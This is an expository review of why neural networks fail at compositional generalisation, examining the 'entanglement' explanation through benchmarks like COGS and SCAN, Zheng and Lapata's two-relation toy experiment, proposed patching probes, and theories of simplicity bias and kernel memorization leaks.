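# Entangled relation representations and failed systematic generalisation in neural networks

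## Systematic generalisation and the entanglement explanation

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A person who understands "red cars" and "blue balls" also understands "red balls", even the first time they hear it. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this ability compositional generalisation, and they have repeatedly found that standard neural networks trained on controlled data lack much of it. A network can score almost perfectly on sentences like those in its training set, then fail on sentences that combine the same words and constructions in new ways. Entanglement is one of several proposed explanations. On this account, the network's internal representation of one part of a sentence changes when an unrelated part changes, and the later stages of the network, which were trained on the old representation, process the new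 one incorrectly.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a dataset in which a model reads an English sentence and writes out its meaning as a logical formula. Zheng and Lapata (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, illustrate the task with the training sentence "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house". Its formula contains the terms `cake.nmod.on(x4, x7)` and `table.nmod.in(x7, x10)`. Here "nmod" marks one noun as modifying another, and the number after each x is a word's position, counting from zero, so the second term places the table (word 7) in the house (word 10). At test time the model has to parse "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house beside the tree". The correct formula keeps both terms unchanged and adds one for the tree and another, `house.nmod.beside(x10, x13)`, for its relation to the house. Only the depth of nesting is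 new, since COGS training sentences nest at most two prepositional phrases inside one another and the test sentences nest between three and twelve. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, networks parsed 96–99% of ordinary test sentences correctly but only 16–35% of the new combinations.

Most of the networks in this literature are sequence-to-sequence models, and most of the recent ones are Transformers. A Transformer encoder starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each input word and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a new vector for each word from a weighted mixture of information about all the words. Each vector that a layer outputs is called a hidden state. A decoder then produces the output one token at a time, using the encoder's final hidden states and the tokens it has already produced. A readout is the decoder or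 any separate classifier that turns a representation into a prediction.

Attention lets the hidden state for "house" encode that a table is in the house. It also lets "beside the tree" alter that hidden state, and the architecture does not limit this mixing to words that matter for a given prediction.

### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to the benchmarks

The worry dates back to at least 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, since any page can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn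 explained systematicity by arguing that sentences and thoughts have parts, and that a part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs.

A footnote in the same paper discusses a closely related case, a network that encodes "John loves the girl" with one feature for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved. These features are conjunctive, meaning that each is active only for one particular combination of parts. John-as-lover then has no more in common with John-as-loved than with any other feature, so a network that can represent "John loves the girl" would not necessarily be able to represent "the girl loves John".

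*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. A network without compositional mechanisms will fail to reproduce systematicity, but one with them may just implement the symbolic system that Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured.

Modern tests turn the argument into a choice of what to leave out of training.

- SCAN, from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asks a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One version holds out every composed command with "jump", which training shows only by itself, although "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all their combinations. Another holds out commands that need more than 22 actions.
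- COGS holds out familiar words in new grammatical roles (a "hedgehog" that training shows only as a subject turns up as an object) and familiar constructions in new arrangements, such as the deeper nesting above.
- CFQ, from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, consists of questions to be turned into database queries. After training on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a model might face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"
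- CoGnition, from Li, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, tests translation from English to Chinese. It places 2,160 phrases, nearly all of them absent from training, into sentence frames taken from the training set, five frames to a phrase.

Unlike the others, CFQ uses a computation rather than an experimenter's judgement to choose what to hold out. Keysers and colleagues define the divergence between the training and test sets as 1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α), where p and q are each item's frequencies in training and test. Divergence is zero when the two distributions match. They keep it at or below 0.02 for atoms (the individual rules) and make it as large as possible for compounds (combinations of rules). For compounds they set α to 0.1, so that the measure depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

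Results on SCAN gave an early hint that the problem was in the representations. The best network reached 99.8% on a random split of the commands but 1.2% on the held-out "jump" commands. Lake and Baroni then compared the encoder's final hidden states for different commands. The nearest training command to "run twice" was "look twice", with a cosine similarity of 0.72, while the nearest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. This is a representational failure, but probably not entanglement, because the network had never grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so there was no otherwise working representation for irrelevant information to disturb.

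The networks in these original experiments were small by current standards, and the experimenters trained them on the test's own data, which limits what the scores imply about today's large models. But this training also lets the experimenters know which combinations were left out, which nobody can know with much confidence for a model trained on a large part of the web.

All four tests measure behaviour, but Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that the 1988 challenge was never about behaviour. A language might have exactly four sentences, which relate a to a, a to b, b to a and b to b. A mind could store the four in a list and behave with perfect systematicity, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and never three. By that standard, a less entangled network that passes COGS would not have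 answered the challenge unless its design guaranteed the result. The entanglement explanation aims only to explain why particular networks fail.

### The argument in steps

Zheng and Lapata gave the explanation its clearest statement for relations. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The relation between "table" and "house" does not depend on what modifies "house".
2. The network's representation of that relation does depend on it.
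3. Training fitted the readout only to representations of the combinations in the training set.
4. A new combination therefore yields a representation that the readout handles wrongly, and the prediction fails.

The independence claim is about the language or the task. It holds by construction in COGS because a grammar generates the sentences and each prepositional phrase modifies the noun just before it. It holds less strictly in ordinary English, where a prepositional phrase can attach to more than one noun and the words in an idiom like "kicked the bucket" do not keep their usual meanings.

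Training data cannot establish independence, even where it holds. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that, without further assumptions, data on some arrangements of objects do not determine the answers for a new arrangement. In one of their examples, a car tends to brake if any signal controlling it shows "walk". In a second model, it tends to brake if an odd number of them do. The two models agree on scenes where at most one signal controls each car. But when two signals control a car, both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. Similarly, a network in which "beside the tree" disturbs "in" is still consistent with its training data. Something else, such as the architecture or the training procedure, has to push the network towards the independent solution.

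An experimenter can measure whether the representation really changes by holding the relation fixed, varying the rest of the sentence and recording the hidden states. These will nearly always change somewhat, so the size of the change needs a baseline, and a natural one is the distance between the representations of different relations. If the representation of "in" shifts a little with context but stays far from that of "on", the shift may not matter.

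Training fits the readout to the training representations almost by definition, but the explanation also needs evidence that the readout is sensitive to the particular shift that occurs. One check would be to freeze the encoder and fit a fresh readout on the new combinations. If the fresh readout recovers "in", the information survived and the original readout could not use it. Otherwise, the encoding has probably lost the relation. Success would not show that the representation supports generalisation, though. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) makes this point about image models, whose features are often decodable without being arranged in a way that carries over to unseen combinations.

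The decoder's attention can select different information for each output token, but Zheng and Lapata argue that this does not help when the encoder's output for an unfamiliar sentence is already faulty.

The last step, from a changed representation to a wrong prediction, is the hardest to support. A badly trained network might have both messy representations and poor predictions without one causing the other. Better evidence would come from an intervention that reduces entanglement and raises accuracy on held-out combinations without changing the data or the network's size. Zheng and Lapata began with a toy case of this kind, in which accuracy on one relation fell to about 55% when the network also had to predict a second.

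Attributing a failure to entanglement also requires ruling out other causes. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces much of the difficulty of COGS to incidental details of how its formulas are written, so a model could in principle represent a sentence well and still be marked wrong because of notation.

### When variation does no harm

A representation can change a great deal with context and still support correct predictions. Suppose the hidden state is h = u(r) + v(c), where u(r) depends only on the relation and v(c) only on the context. A linear readout gives each candidate relation k the score w(k)·h = w(k)·u(r) + w(k)·v(c) and picks the relation with the highest score. If w(k)·v(c) is the same for every k, context shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect which relation is picked, however large v(c) is.

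*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) states this idea informally: when the factors are linearly available, a later learner can use the relevant ones and ignore the rest. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a formal version. For linear readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, stable transfer to unseen combinations requires the representation to be a sum of one part per factor, with the parts for different factors orthogonal to each other. In the binary case, these two conditions are also sufficient. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that when the representation has this sum structure, two combinations per concept value can be enough for a linear classifier to classify all the others correctly.

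Adding a third term gives h = u(r) + v(c) + m(r, c), where m depends on the particular pairing. For a held-out pairing, the readout was fitted without m(r, c), and training did not push the weights w(k) to be insensitive to it. The argument depends on this harmful case. The sentence with the tree carries a further risk. Its third nested phrase is itself new, so even a purely additive v(c) might point in a direction that the readout was never trained to disregard.

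### Four senses of "entangled"

Papers that report on entanglement do not all mean the same thing by it, and their results do not simply add up.

Zheng and Lapata use "entangled" to mean varying with context, which is also its meaning in the argument above. The representation of a relation is entangled if it changes when independent parts of the sentence change. In the notation just used, either v or m would make the representation entangled, so the definition alone does not separate the harmless case from the harmful one.

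In work on images, "entangled" more often means that factors share dimensions. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition of disentanglement, but two common requirements are that each coordinate of the vector capture at most one factor (modularity) and that each factor occupy a single coordinate (compactness). A representation can fail both without making a linear readout any less accurate. For example, if a representation keeps relation and context in separate coordinates, rotating it can mix the two in every coordinate, but a readout whose weights are rotated to match will give exactly the same predictions.

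Separating factors also differs from discarding them. *Representation Learning* (2012) treats invariant features and disentangled factors as related but distinct goals. A parser, for example, has to retain "beside" so that it can output it later. In *Layer-wise Representation Fusion for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend the term "entanglement" further, to syntactic and semantic information that has become mixed in the top layers of the encoder and decoder.

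Non-additive mixing refers to the m term alone. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse it in the output of kernel models, which learn only a readout on top of fixed features. For an input with two parts, the output on training examples is f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2), where f12 has a separate value for each pair seen. On an unseen pair, the output is only f1(z1) + f2(z2). Generalisation can still fail even though the inputs are disentangled from the start, so a disentangled representation does not guarantee that the readout will generalise.

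Interference between updates is a matter of how a network learns. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, consider two concepts with representations a and b, computed by the same layer from activations α and β. One training step of size η that uses both concepts changes the first by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the training loss. The term on the right is the effect on a of learning about b, and it grows with the overlap α·β. Two people with similar names are an example: what the network learns about one leaks into what it stores about the other. Wang and Sun regard the overlap as a problem only during learning, and think that shared structure in the finished representations is fine and often useful.

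They use a separate term, inconsistency, for when a network represents the same person differently as the subject it reads and as the object it predicts. Despite its name, inconsistency is closer to the argument about the table and the house than what they call "entanglement" is, because in that argument too the representation of one thing changes with its surroundings.

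## A toy experiment with two relations

In their toy experiment, Zheng and Lapata reduce a sentence to two relations. Each full input has five symbols, [e, r1, e, r2, e]. The three e's are the same symbol and stand in for nouns such as "cake", "table" and "house". The symbol r1 is one of ten relation symbols, and r2 is one of ten others. The network has to name the relation between the first e and the middle e, and between the middle e and the last. Each relation symbol has exactly one correct label, so the network can name either relation without knowing the other.

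The training set contains 20 inputs. Ten have five symbols, with r1 fixed and r2 taking each of its ten values. The other ten have three symbols, [e, r1, e], one for each value of r1. Every relation symbol therefore appears in training, but r2 appears with only one value of r1. The test set contains the remaining 9 × 10 = 90 pairs of r1 and r2.

Suppose the relations are English words and the fixed r1 is "on". Training contains "e on e in e", "e on e with e" and eight more like them, plus short inputs such as "e on e" and "e beside e". One of the 90 test inputs is "e beside e in e".

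The network turns each symbol into a vector, and a Transformer encoder converts the five vectors into five hidden states, h1 to h5. To predict r1, the network joins h1 and h3 end to end and feeds the result to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward classifier. It predicts r2 the same way from h3 and h5.

The middle state, h3, feeds both predictions, which makes it a likely place for interference, but this overlap doesn't force the two relations to interfere. The encoder could store the identity of r1 only in h1 and that of r2 only in h5, leaving h3 the same for all relations. But attention also allows h3 and h5 to pick up r1, and training on the 20 inputs doesn't penalise this.

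### Three training conditions

Zheng and Lapata trained the network in three ways and tested each on the 90 new pairs.

| Condition | Training inputs | Relations to name | Accuracy on r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | the ten five-symbol inputs | r2 | 100% |
| Joint training | all 20 | r1 and r2 | about 55% |
| Joint training with marks | all 20 | r1 and r2, in separate passes | 97% |

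Under separate training, the network has never processed "beside" before the test. This condition omits the short inputs because they have no r2 to name, so all ten training inputs have "on" in second position. At test, a new vector is in that position, and attention can carry it into h3 and h5. The classifier still answers "in" for "e beside e in e", and it also gets the other 89 pairs right.

Joint training teaches the network to predict "beside" in "e beside e", using h1 and h3, and to predict both "on" and "in" in "e on e in e". But during training it only predicted r2 from versions of h3 and h5 computed with "on" in the sentence. On "e beside e in e" it may or may not predict "in". The published figure is an overall accuracy, equivalent to about 50 of the 90 pairs. Guessing among ten labels would get about nine right, so the network still extracts a good deal of information about r2.

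Unfamiliar material alone can't explain the failure, because "beside" did no harm when it was completely new but a lot of harm once the network had learned to name it.

The remedy adds a mark, 1 or 0, to each symbol. The network learns a vector for each mark and processes it along with the symbol. The marks are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 when the network has to name r1, and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 when it has to name r2. It encodes "e beside e in e" twice, once with "e beside e" marked 1, where the answer should be "beside", and once with "e in e" marked 1, where the answer should be "in". The reported accuracy is 97%, or about 87 of the 90 pairs, presumably on r2 as in the other two conditions.

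Unlike separate training, marking needs only one network. Zheng and Lapata reject a separate network for each relation as impractical for real sentences, because the number of possible relations grows with the square of the sentence length. But marking requires somebody to know in advance which words matter for which relation. Their main model instead re-encodes the input at each output step.

### What the accuracies imply about the hidden states

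Zheng and Lapata conclude that joint training leaves the representations entangled, but they report no measurements of the toy network's hidden states. Accuracy alone supports part of the conclusion. At test time, the classifier is a fixed function of h3 and h5, so if it outputs "in" for "e on e in e" and something else for "e beside e in e", then h3 or h5 must have changed when "beside" replaced "on". This applies to all of the roughly 40 failures if the network classifies r2 correctly on its ten training inputs, which is very likely for such a small set. So for the failing pairs, the representation varies with irrelevant context in a way that affects the classifier's output.

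Perfect accuracy after separate training does not show that h3 and h5 stayed still. They might move as far in that network as in the jointly trained one, and the classifier might still give the right answers. Joint training could then have lowered accuracy by making the classifier more sensitive to the movement, without making the states any more entangled.

The claim that the separately trained network "learns to ignore" r1 needs some care, because r1 never varied in that condition. Training therefore gave the network no evidence that r1 was irrelevant and no particular reward for ignoring it. The symbol "on" contributed a constant, which the classifier could absorb. Zheng and Lapata attribute the good generalisation to simplicity bias, a tendency of trained networks to settle on the simplest pattern that fits the data.

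They also take the 100% result as evidence that neural networks capture structure and don't just memorise sentences. This seems right but modest, because a ten-entry table from r2 to its label would pass the same test. Such a table is more general than a list of whole inputs, since it depends on only one position, but it captures very little of the structure of a sentence.

Zheng and Lapata don't report the number of encoder layers in the toy experiment or how much results varied across random initialisations, which also limits what we can conclude from the 55%. With 20 training inputs, that average might come from runs that all score about 55%, or from a mix of near-perfect and very bad runs. A mix would suggest that joint training makes the good solution less likely but still possible.

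They also leave out the accuracy on r1, which matters because a network could fail to generalise for a rather different reason. The correct r1 label for all ten five-symbol training inputs is "on", so a network could learn to answer "on" whenever it receives five symbols, fit the training data perfectly and then get r1 wrong on all 90 test pairs.

### Objective and data change together

Moving from separate to joint training requires the network to name r1 and adds ten training inputs. Either change could cause the drop in accuracy.

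Nine of the ten r1 symbols occur only in short inputs, so in the joint training set "beside" is never followed by a second relation. A network that exploited this pattern might encode the middle e of "e beside e in e" as if it were the last symbol of "e beside e", which would harm its prediction of r2. Zheng and Lapata use the success of separate training to rule out a spurious correlation between r1 and the label of r2. But their argument doesn't cover the correlation between r1 and input length, which is absent from the separate training set.

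Two controls would help here:

- Train on all 20 inputs, but give every short input the same arbitrary label. The network then processes the same data without having to tell the r1 symbols apart. If accuracy on r2 stays near 100%, the demand to name r1 is probably what does the damage. If it falls to about 55%, the short inputs are enough by themselves.
- Keep both relations as targets, but let r1 take two or three values in the five-symbol training inputs. This weakens the link between r1 and length. It would also show how much variety the network needs before it generalises to the remaining values.

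Marking partly addresses this confound. It keeps all 20 inputs and both targets, and accuracy on r2 still reaches 97%, so neither the short inputs nor the extra target makes failure inevitable. The result also suggests that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure, because a single network handles both tasks.

But the marks indicate which relation the network should name and which symbols are relevant, and the unmarked network never had this information. In the passes that name r2, every training input has "on" in second position with a mark of 0, just as every training input for the separate network had "on" there. "Beside" appears in training only with a mark of 1. The marked network could therefore learn two nearly independent procedures and use the marks to switch between them. The r2 procedure would then have trained under almost the same conditions as the separate network.

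The 97% result involves some generalisation, since "beside" with a mark of 0 is a new combination. Training helps with this only indirectly. When the network has to name r1 in a five-symbol input, r2 varies and has a mark of 0, but doesn't affect the answer. The network may learn from this to ignore unmarked symbols in general.

A different mark would separate the benefit of knowing which relation to predict from the benefit of knowing where to look. An experimenter could attach the same mark to all five symbols, with one value when the target is r1 and another when it is r2. This would identify the task without pointing to any particular symbol. If accuracy still reached 97%, identifying the task would be enough. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the benefit would depend on knowing where to look, and a method without explicit pointers would have to learn where to look.

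### Replication and similar experiments

The toy experiment appears to have no published replication. Zheng and Lapata's released code includes scripts for COGS, CFQ, CoGnition and a later translation benchmark, but not for the toy experiment. In *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zheng and Lapata (2022) started from the entanglement finding but added that the problem "does not occur very frequently", since ordinary Transformers do well on many translation and parsing benchmarks. The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often entanglement causes errors in practice.

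In the closest recent analogue, *Reachability Is Not Generalization*, Li and Xiao (2026) studied systems that recognise assembly actions in video. Each action combines a verb with a noun, such as tightening a screw. In a shared system, one encoder feeds both a verb classifier and a noun classifier. In an independent system, each classifier has its own encoder, and the system combines their outputs only at the end. Li and Xiao kept some verb–noun pairs out of training, but each verb and noun still appeared in other training pairs.

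On the held-out pairs, the shared systems named 1.7%, 7.9% and 6.1% of actions correctly on three datasets, while the independent systems named 12.8%, 21.1% and 23.3%. On familiar pairs, the two designs differed by at most about four percentage points.

Li and Xiao also compared each classifier under joint and separate training. Joint training changed accuracy on familiar pairs by less than two points in either direction, but the drop from familiar to held-out pairs was 5.9 to 14.5 points larger after joint training. Both conditions used the same training pairs, so this comparison avoids the main confound in the toy experiment.

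An independent system has two encoders, and so more parameters than a shared one. But most of its advantage remained when Li and Xiao froze half of each encoder to match the number of trainable parameters in the shared system. Their model selection, if anything, favoured the shared systems, because they selected those partly on accuracy for held-out pairs and the independent classifiers on familiar pairs only.

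Separate training helped less with video than in the toy experiment, where it gave perfect generalisation. The independent video systems still got more than three-quarters of the held-out actions wrong. In real video, some verbs and nouns occur together more often than others, so an encoder that learns only verbs can still use the object in view as a cue. Accuracy on a held-out pair was also higher when more training examples contained its verb or noun, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.69.

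Li and Xiao attribute the penalty from joint training to "component entanglement", but they also infer this from accuracy. Some of their results suggest that part of the error arises in the final scoring. The correct pair was often among the top candidates but not ranked first. Correcting the scores for how common each verb and noun was in training raised accuracy on held-out pairs by up to 4.2 points on one dataset, without retraining.

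*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) provides a similar comparison using images of digits, where some of the labels follow a compositional rule and others don't. A dense network used the same layers for both kinds of label, while a split network had two parallel sets of convolutional layers. Each set had half as many filters as the dense network, so extra filters can't account for any advantage of the split network. Only the split network learned a version of the compositional rule that generalised well, with training and test error both near zero.

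Together, these experiments make it fairly believable that sharing an encoder between predictions can hurt generalisation to new combinations. They are weaker evidence that entangled hidden states are the reason, because neither comparison relies on measuring how the states move.

### Probes that would settle it

The toy has only 100 possible five-symbol inputs, so an experimenter could record h3 and h5 for every one of them. It would be best to do this for many random initialisations, under both separate and joint training. Each state then splits exactly into four parts:

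h(r1, r2) = μ + a(r1) + b(r2) + m(r1, r2).

Here μ is the average over all 100 inputs, a(r1) is the average shift for a given r1, b(r2) is the average shift for a given r2, and m(r1, r2) is the remainder for the pair. Swapping "on" for "beside" while keeping "in" changes a and m but not b. If joint training causes entanglement, a and m should be larger relative to b in the jointly trained networks. If their sizes relative to b are about the same in both sets of networks, the classifier becomes a more likely explanation.

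The experimenter could use the same recordings to test the idea about input length, by checking whether h3 in "e beside e in e" is closer to h3 in "e beside e" or to h3 in "e on e in e". If it is much closer to the state from the short input, especially if this happens mainly in the failing pairs, the link between r1 and length is probably part of the problem.

The size of a movement does not show whether it matters, though. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained MLPs to report two independent features of a string of bits. One feature was the value of a single bit, and the other was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

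Lampinen and colleagues then pushed the hidden states along the direction associated with each feature. This flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the other unchanged, except when they pushed extremely far along the direction for the odd-sum feature. Flipping the answers about the odd-sum feature took much smaller pushes. So a small movement can reverse a prediction that a larger movement in another direction leaves unchanged.

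There is also evidence that partly entangled representations can support good generalisation. The models in *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) never fully separated their representations of the objects in a scene, yet they still predicted the behaviour of new combinations of objects. The overlap may have helped, because pushing a red cube and pushing a blue cube in the same direction changed the representation in similar ways.

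A second probe would accordingly ask how much of the movement affects the classifier. Let Δ be the change in the joined vector [h3, h5] when "beside" replaces "on". With a linear classifier, the score of "in" minus the score of a rival label k changes by

(w(in) − w(k)) · Δ,

where w(in) and w(k) are the classifier's weights for the two labels. Suppose "in" originally leads by 3 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 1. A movement of length 10 at right angles to that difference leaves the lead unchanged. A movement of length 4 directly against it turns the lead into a deficit of 1, and the answer is wrong.

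The toy's classifier is an MLP, so the directions it is sensitive to depend on its input. The experimenter can instead gradually add the whole of Δ and record how the lead changes. In a failing pair, the lead has to change enough to overturn the answer. Successful pairs are more informative. If the separately trained networks show equally large movements that barely affect the lead, they generalise because their classifiers tolerate the variation that context still causes in their states.

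Activation patching would then test which movement causes the failure. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method as running two inputs, then rerunning one with a single activation copied from the other. In the toy experiment, this could mean running "e beside e in e" with the h3 from "e on e in e". If the answer changes from wrong to "in", restoring h3 was enough to repair the failure. The same test works for h5. Replacing both at once would be uninformative, because the classifier would then receive exactly what it received in training.

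Patching only one of the two states can mislead, because its effect may depend on the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, distinguish denoising, which copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, from noising, which does the reverse. They show that the two measure different quantities. For the toy, let Y(x, z) be the lead of "in" when h3 comes from the input with x and h5 from the input with z. The difference between the noising and denoising effects of h3 is then the interaction

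Y(on, on) − Y(on, beside) − Y(beside, on) + Y(beside, beside).

Suppose these four leads are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and −1. The answer is wrong only when both states come from the "beside" input. Restoring h3 raises the lead by 3.5 and repairs the failure, so h3 looks crucial. But corrupting h3 in the clean run lowers the lead by only 0.5, so it looks almost irrelevant. The interaction is −3, and the failure depends on both states changing together.

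Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two methods ranked components in language models almost identically when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The rankings diverged much more when the inputs were less alike. The toy inputs also differ in a single symbol, but the jointly trained network has to distinguish "on" from "beside", so their vectors may still be far apart. An experimenter should therefore calculate all four leads, which takes little computation for a network this small.

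A simple way to summarise the results is the flip rate from *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), the share of matched input pairs in which a patch changes the network's prediction. For the toy experiment, the most useful version would be the share of failures that a patch repairs. Patching at earlier layers could also show where r1 starts to affect the r2 prediction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses a similar method on stories about families. It replaces one relation with "brother" or "sister", then patches the states at the replaced word and the final word, layer by layer.

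## Theory of when training mixes or separates factors

Zheng and Lapata attribute the success of separate training to simplicity bias. They argue that joint training entangles the two relations because h3 has to keep information about both. But a hidden state can hold two pieces of information without mixing them, so the explanation also needs an account of when training produces mixtures. Several partial theories of this exist. They start from different assumptions, and one seems at first to contradict the toy experiment.

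### Simplicity bias

Zheng and Lapata take the idea from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), which defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

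Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, then shuffled features at test time. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. In an image version, each input combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or a truck. The networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet, one of the architectures, could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their small initial values, so the feature has little effect on even the hidden units.

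This supports the idea that networks tend to leave out features they don't need, but they can also leave out features that matter. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always predicted it. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of test examples wrong.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the tendency into a prediction about how much data it takes to overcome. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, whose expected length, apart from a constant, is

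L(p) + N · D(p).

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because p's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but needs half a bit less per label. The simple model then gives the shorter total when there are fewer than 2,000 examples, and the complex model does when there are more.

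Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also correlated with the answer, and in some experiments so did a watermark that was more informative than the shape but harder to learn. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape, or from shape to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. More data helped when the reliable feature was the complex one and hurt when it was the simple one. Marty and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias neither ensures nor prevents generalisation.

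In the toy experiment, a function that names r2 from r2 alone fits the training labels perfectly, and so does one that also uses r1. D is zero for both, so the choice between them depends on L. This is true under both joint and separate training. The compact solution to the joint task is two ten-entry tables, one for each relation.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar point by counting the ways to assign one of four outputs to each of four objects that differ in two binary attributes. Of the 256 possible assignments, eight preserve the attributes, so that each part of the output depends on one attribute. Another 16 give every object its own output but lack this structure. The eight have shorter descriptions because they need only a rule for each attribute instead of a list of objects.

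Simplicity bias seems to predict that joint training should generalise too. Joint training might fail to do so because a mixed solution is simpler for this particular network. The definition allows this, because L depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns the function as examples accumulate. A Transformer that shares its layers between two predictions might well learn a mixed solution more quickly, but showing this would require measurements of the network, which Zheng and Lapata don't provide.

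There is some evidence that Transformers learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on a text dataset and tested it on statistical copies of the dataset that kept only the interactions among a limited number of tokens. Its loss on copies with low-order interactions levelled off after about 60 passes through the data, while its loss on copies with higher-order interactions kept falling. If hidden states follow the same order, the non-additive part m(r, c) might grow mainly in later training. This is speculative, since Rende and colleagues measured predictions of missing words, not how the hidden states encode relations.

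### What a conjunctive feature does to the answer

Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory assumes fixed features and applies when the similarity of two inputs (the inner product of their feature vectors) depends only on how many parts they share. Codes that give each part its own coordinate have this property. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that if the inputs to a very wide random network have this property, its hidden layers do too.

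Their main theorem extends the two-part formula given earlier to any number of parts. A kernel model's output is a sum of values, one for each part and one for each combination of parts in the input that also occurred together in training. The model can therefore generalise only on tasks whose answers have this form. After learning that A is equivalent to B and B to C, it can't infer that A is equivalent to C, because no sum of one value for A and one for C gives the right answer for every pair.

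Even when the right answer is a sum, the model may not learn it. Suppose the task is to add two parts, each worth −1 or +1. Training covers (−1, −1), (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), whose sums are −2, 0 and 0. The held-out combination is (+1, +1), whose sum is 2. Two different inputs have similarity s if they share a part and 0 if they don't. An input's similarity to itself is 2s + c, where each part contributes s and the conjunctive feature specific to that pair contributes c.

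Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Let a be the weight on (−1, −1) and b the weight on each of the other two, which are equal by symmetry. Fitting the training sums exactly requires

(2s + c)a + 2sb = −2
sa + (2s + c)b = 0.

Among all readouts that fit the data, this solution has the smallest weights, and gradient descent finds it when it starts from zero. Solving for b gives 2s / ((2s + c)² − 2s²). The held-out input shares one part with each of the two mixed inputs and nothing with (−1, −1), so the prediction is 2sb, or

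4s² / ((2s + c)² − 2s²).

Without the conjunctive feature, c = 0 and the prediction is 2, which is correct. With c = s, it is 4/7.

The values the model learns explain the shortfall. With c = s, it assigns −4/7 to a −1 and 2/7 to a +1, and adds a further −6/7 for the pair (−1, −1) and 2/7 for each mixed pair. These values give the right total for every training input. The model has learned no pair value for (+1, +1), so its output is only 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7. With c = 0, the model can assign values only to the individual parts, and it learns exactly −1 and +1.

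The features represent both parts equally strongly in the two cases, so no information about the parts is missing. The prediction falls short because the conjunctive feature produces part of the output during training but contributes nothing at test. Once c exceeds about 0.45s, the prediction is closer to 0 than to the correct sum of 2, so rounding to the nearest possible sum gives the wrong answer.

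Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In a larger example, the parts are worth whole numbers from −4 to 4, and training covers every pair in which at least one part is worth 0. If c is half of s, the model shrinks every held-out sum to two-thirds of its true value, so 3 + 4 comes out as about 4.7. More varied training reduces the leak. If training covers all pairs in which at least one part lies between −2 and 2, the model predicts about 91% of the true value of each held-out sum. Depth can make generalisation worse. As the number of layers in a random network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) grows without limit, conjunctive features for the whole input come to dominate, and the model turns into a look-up table.

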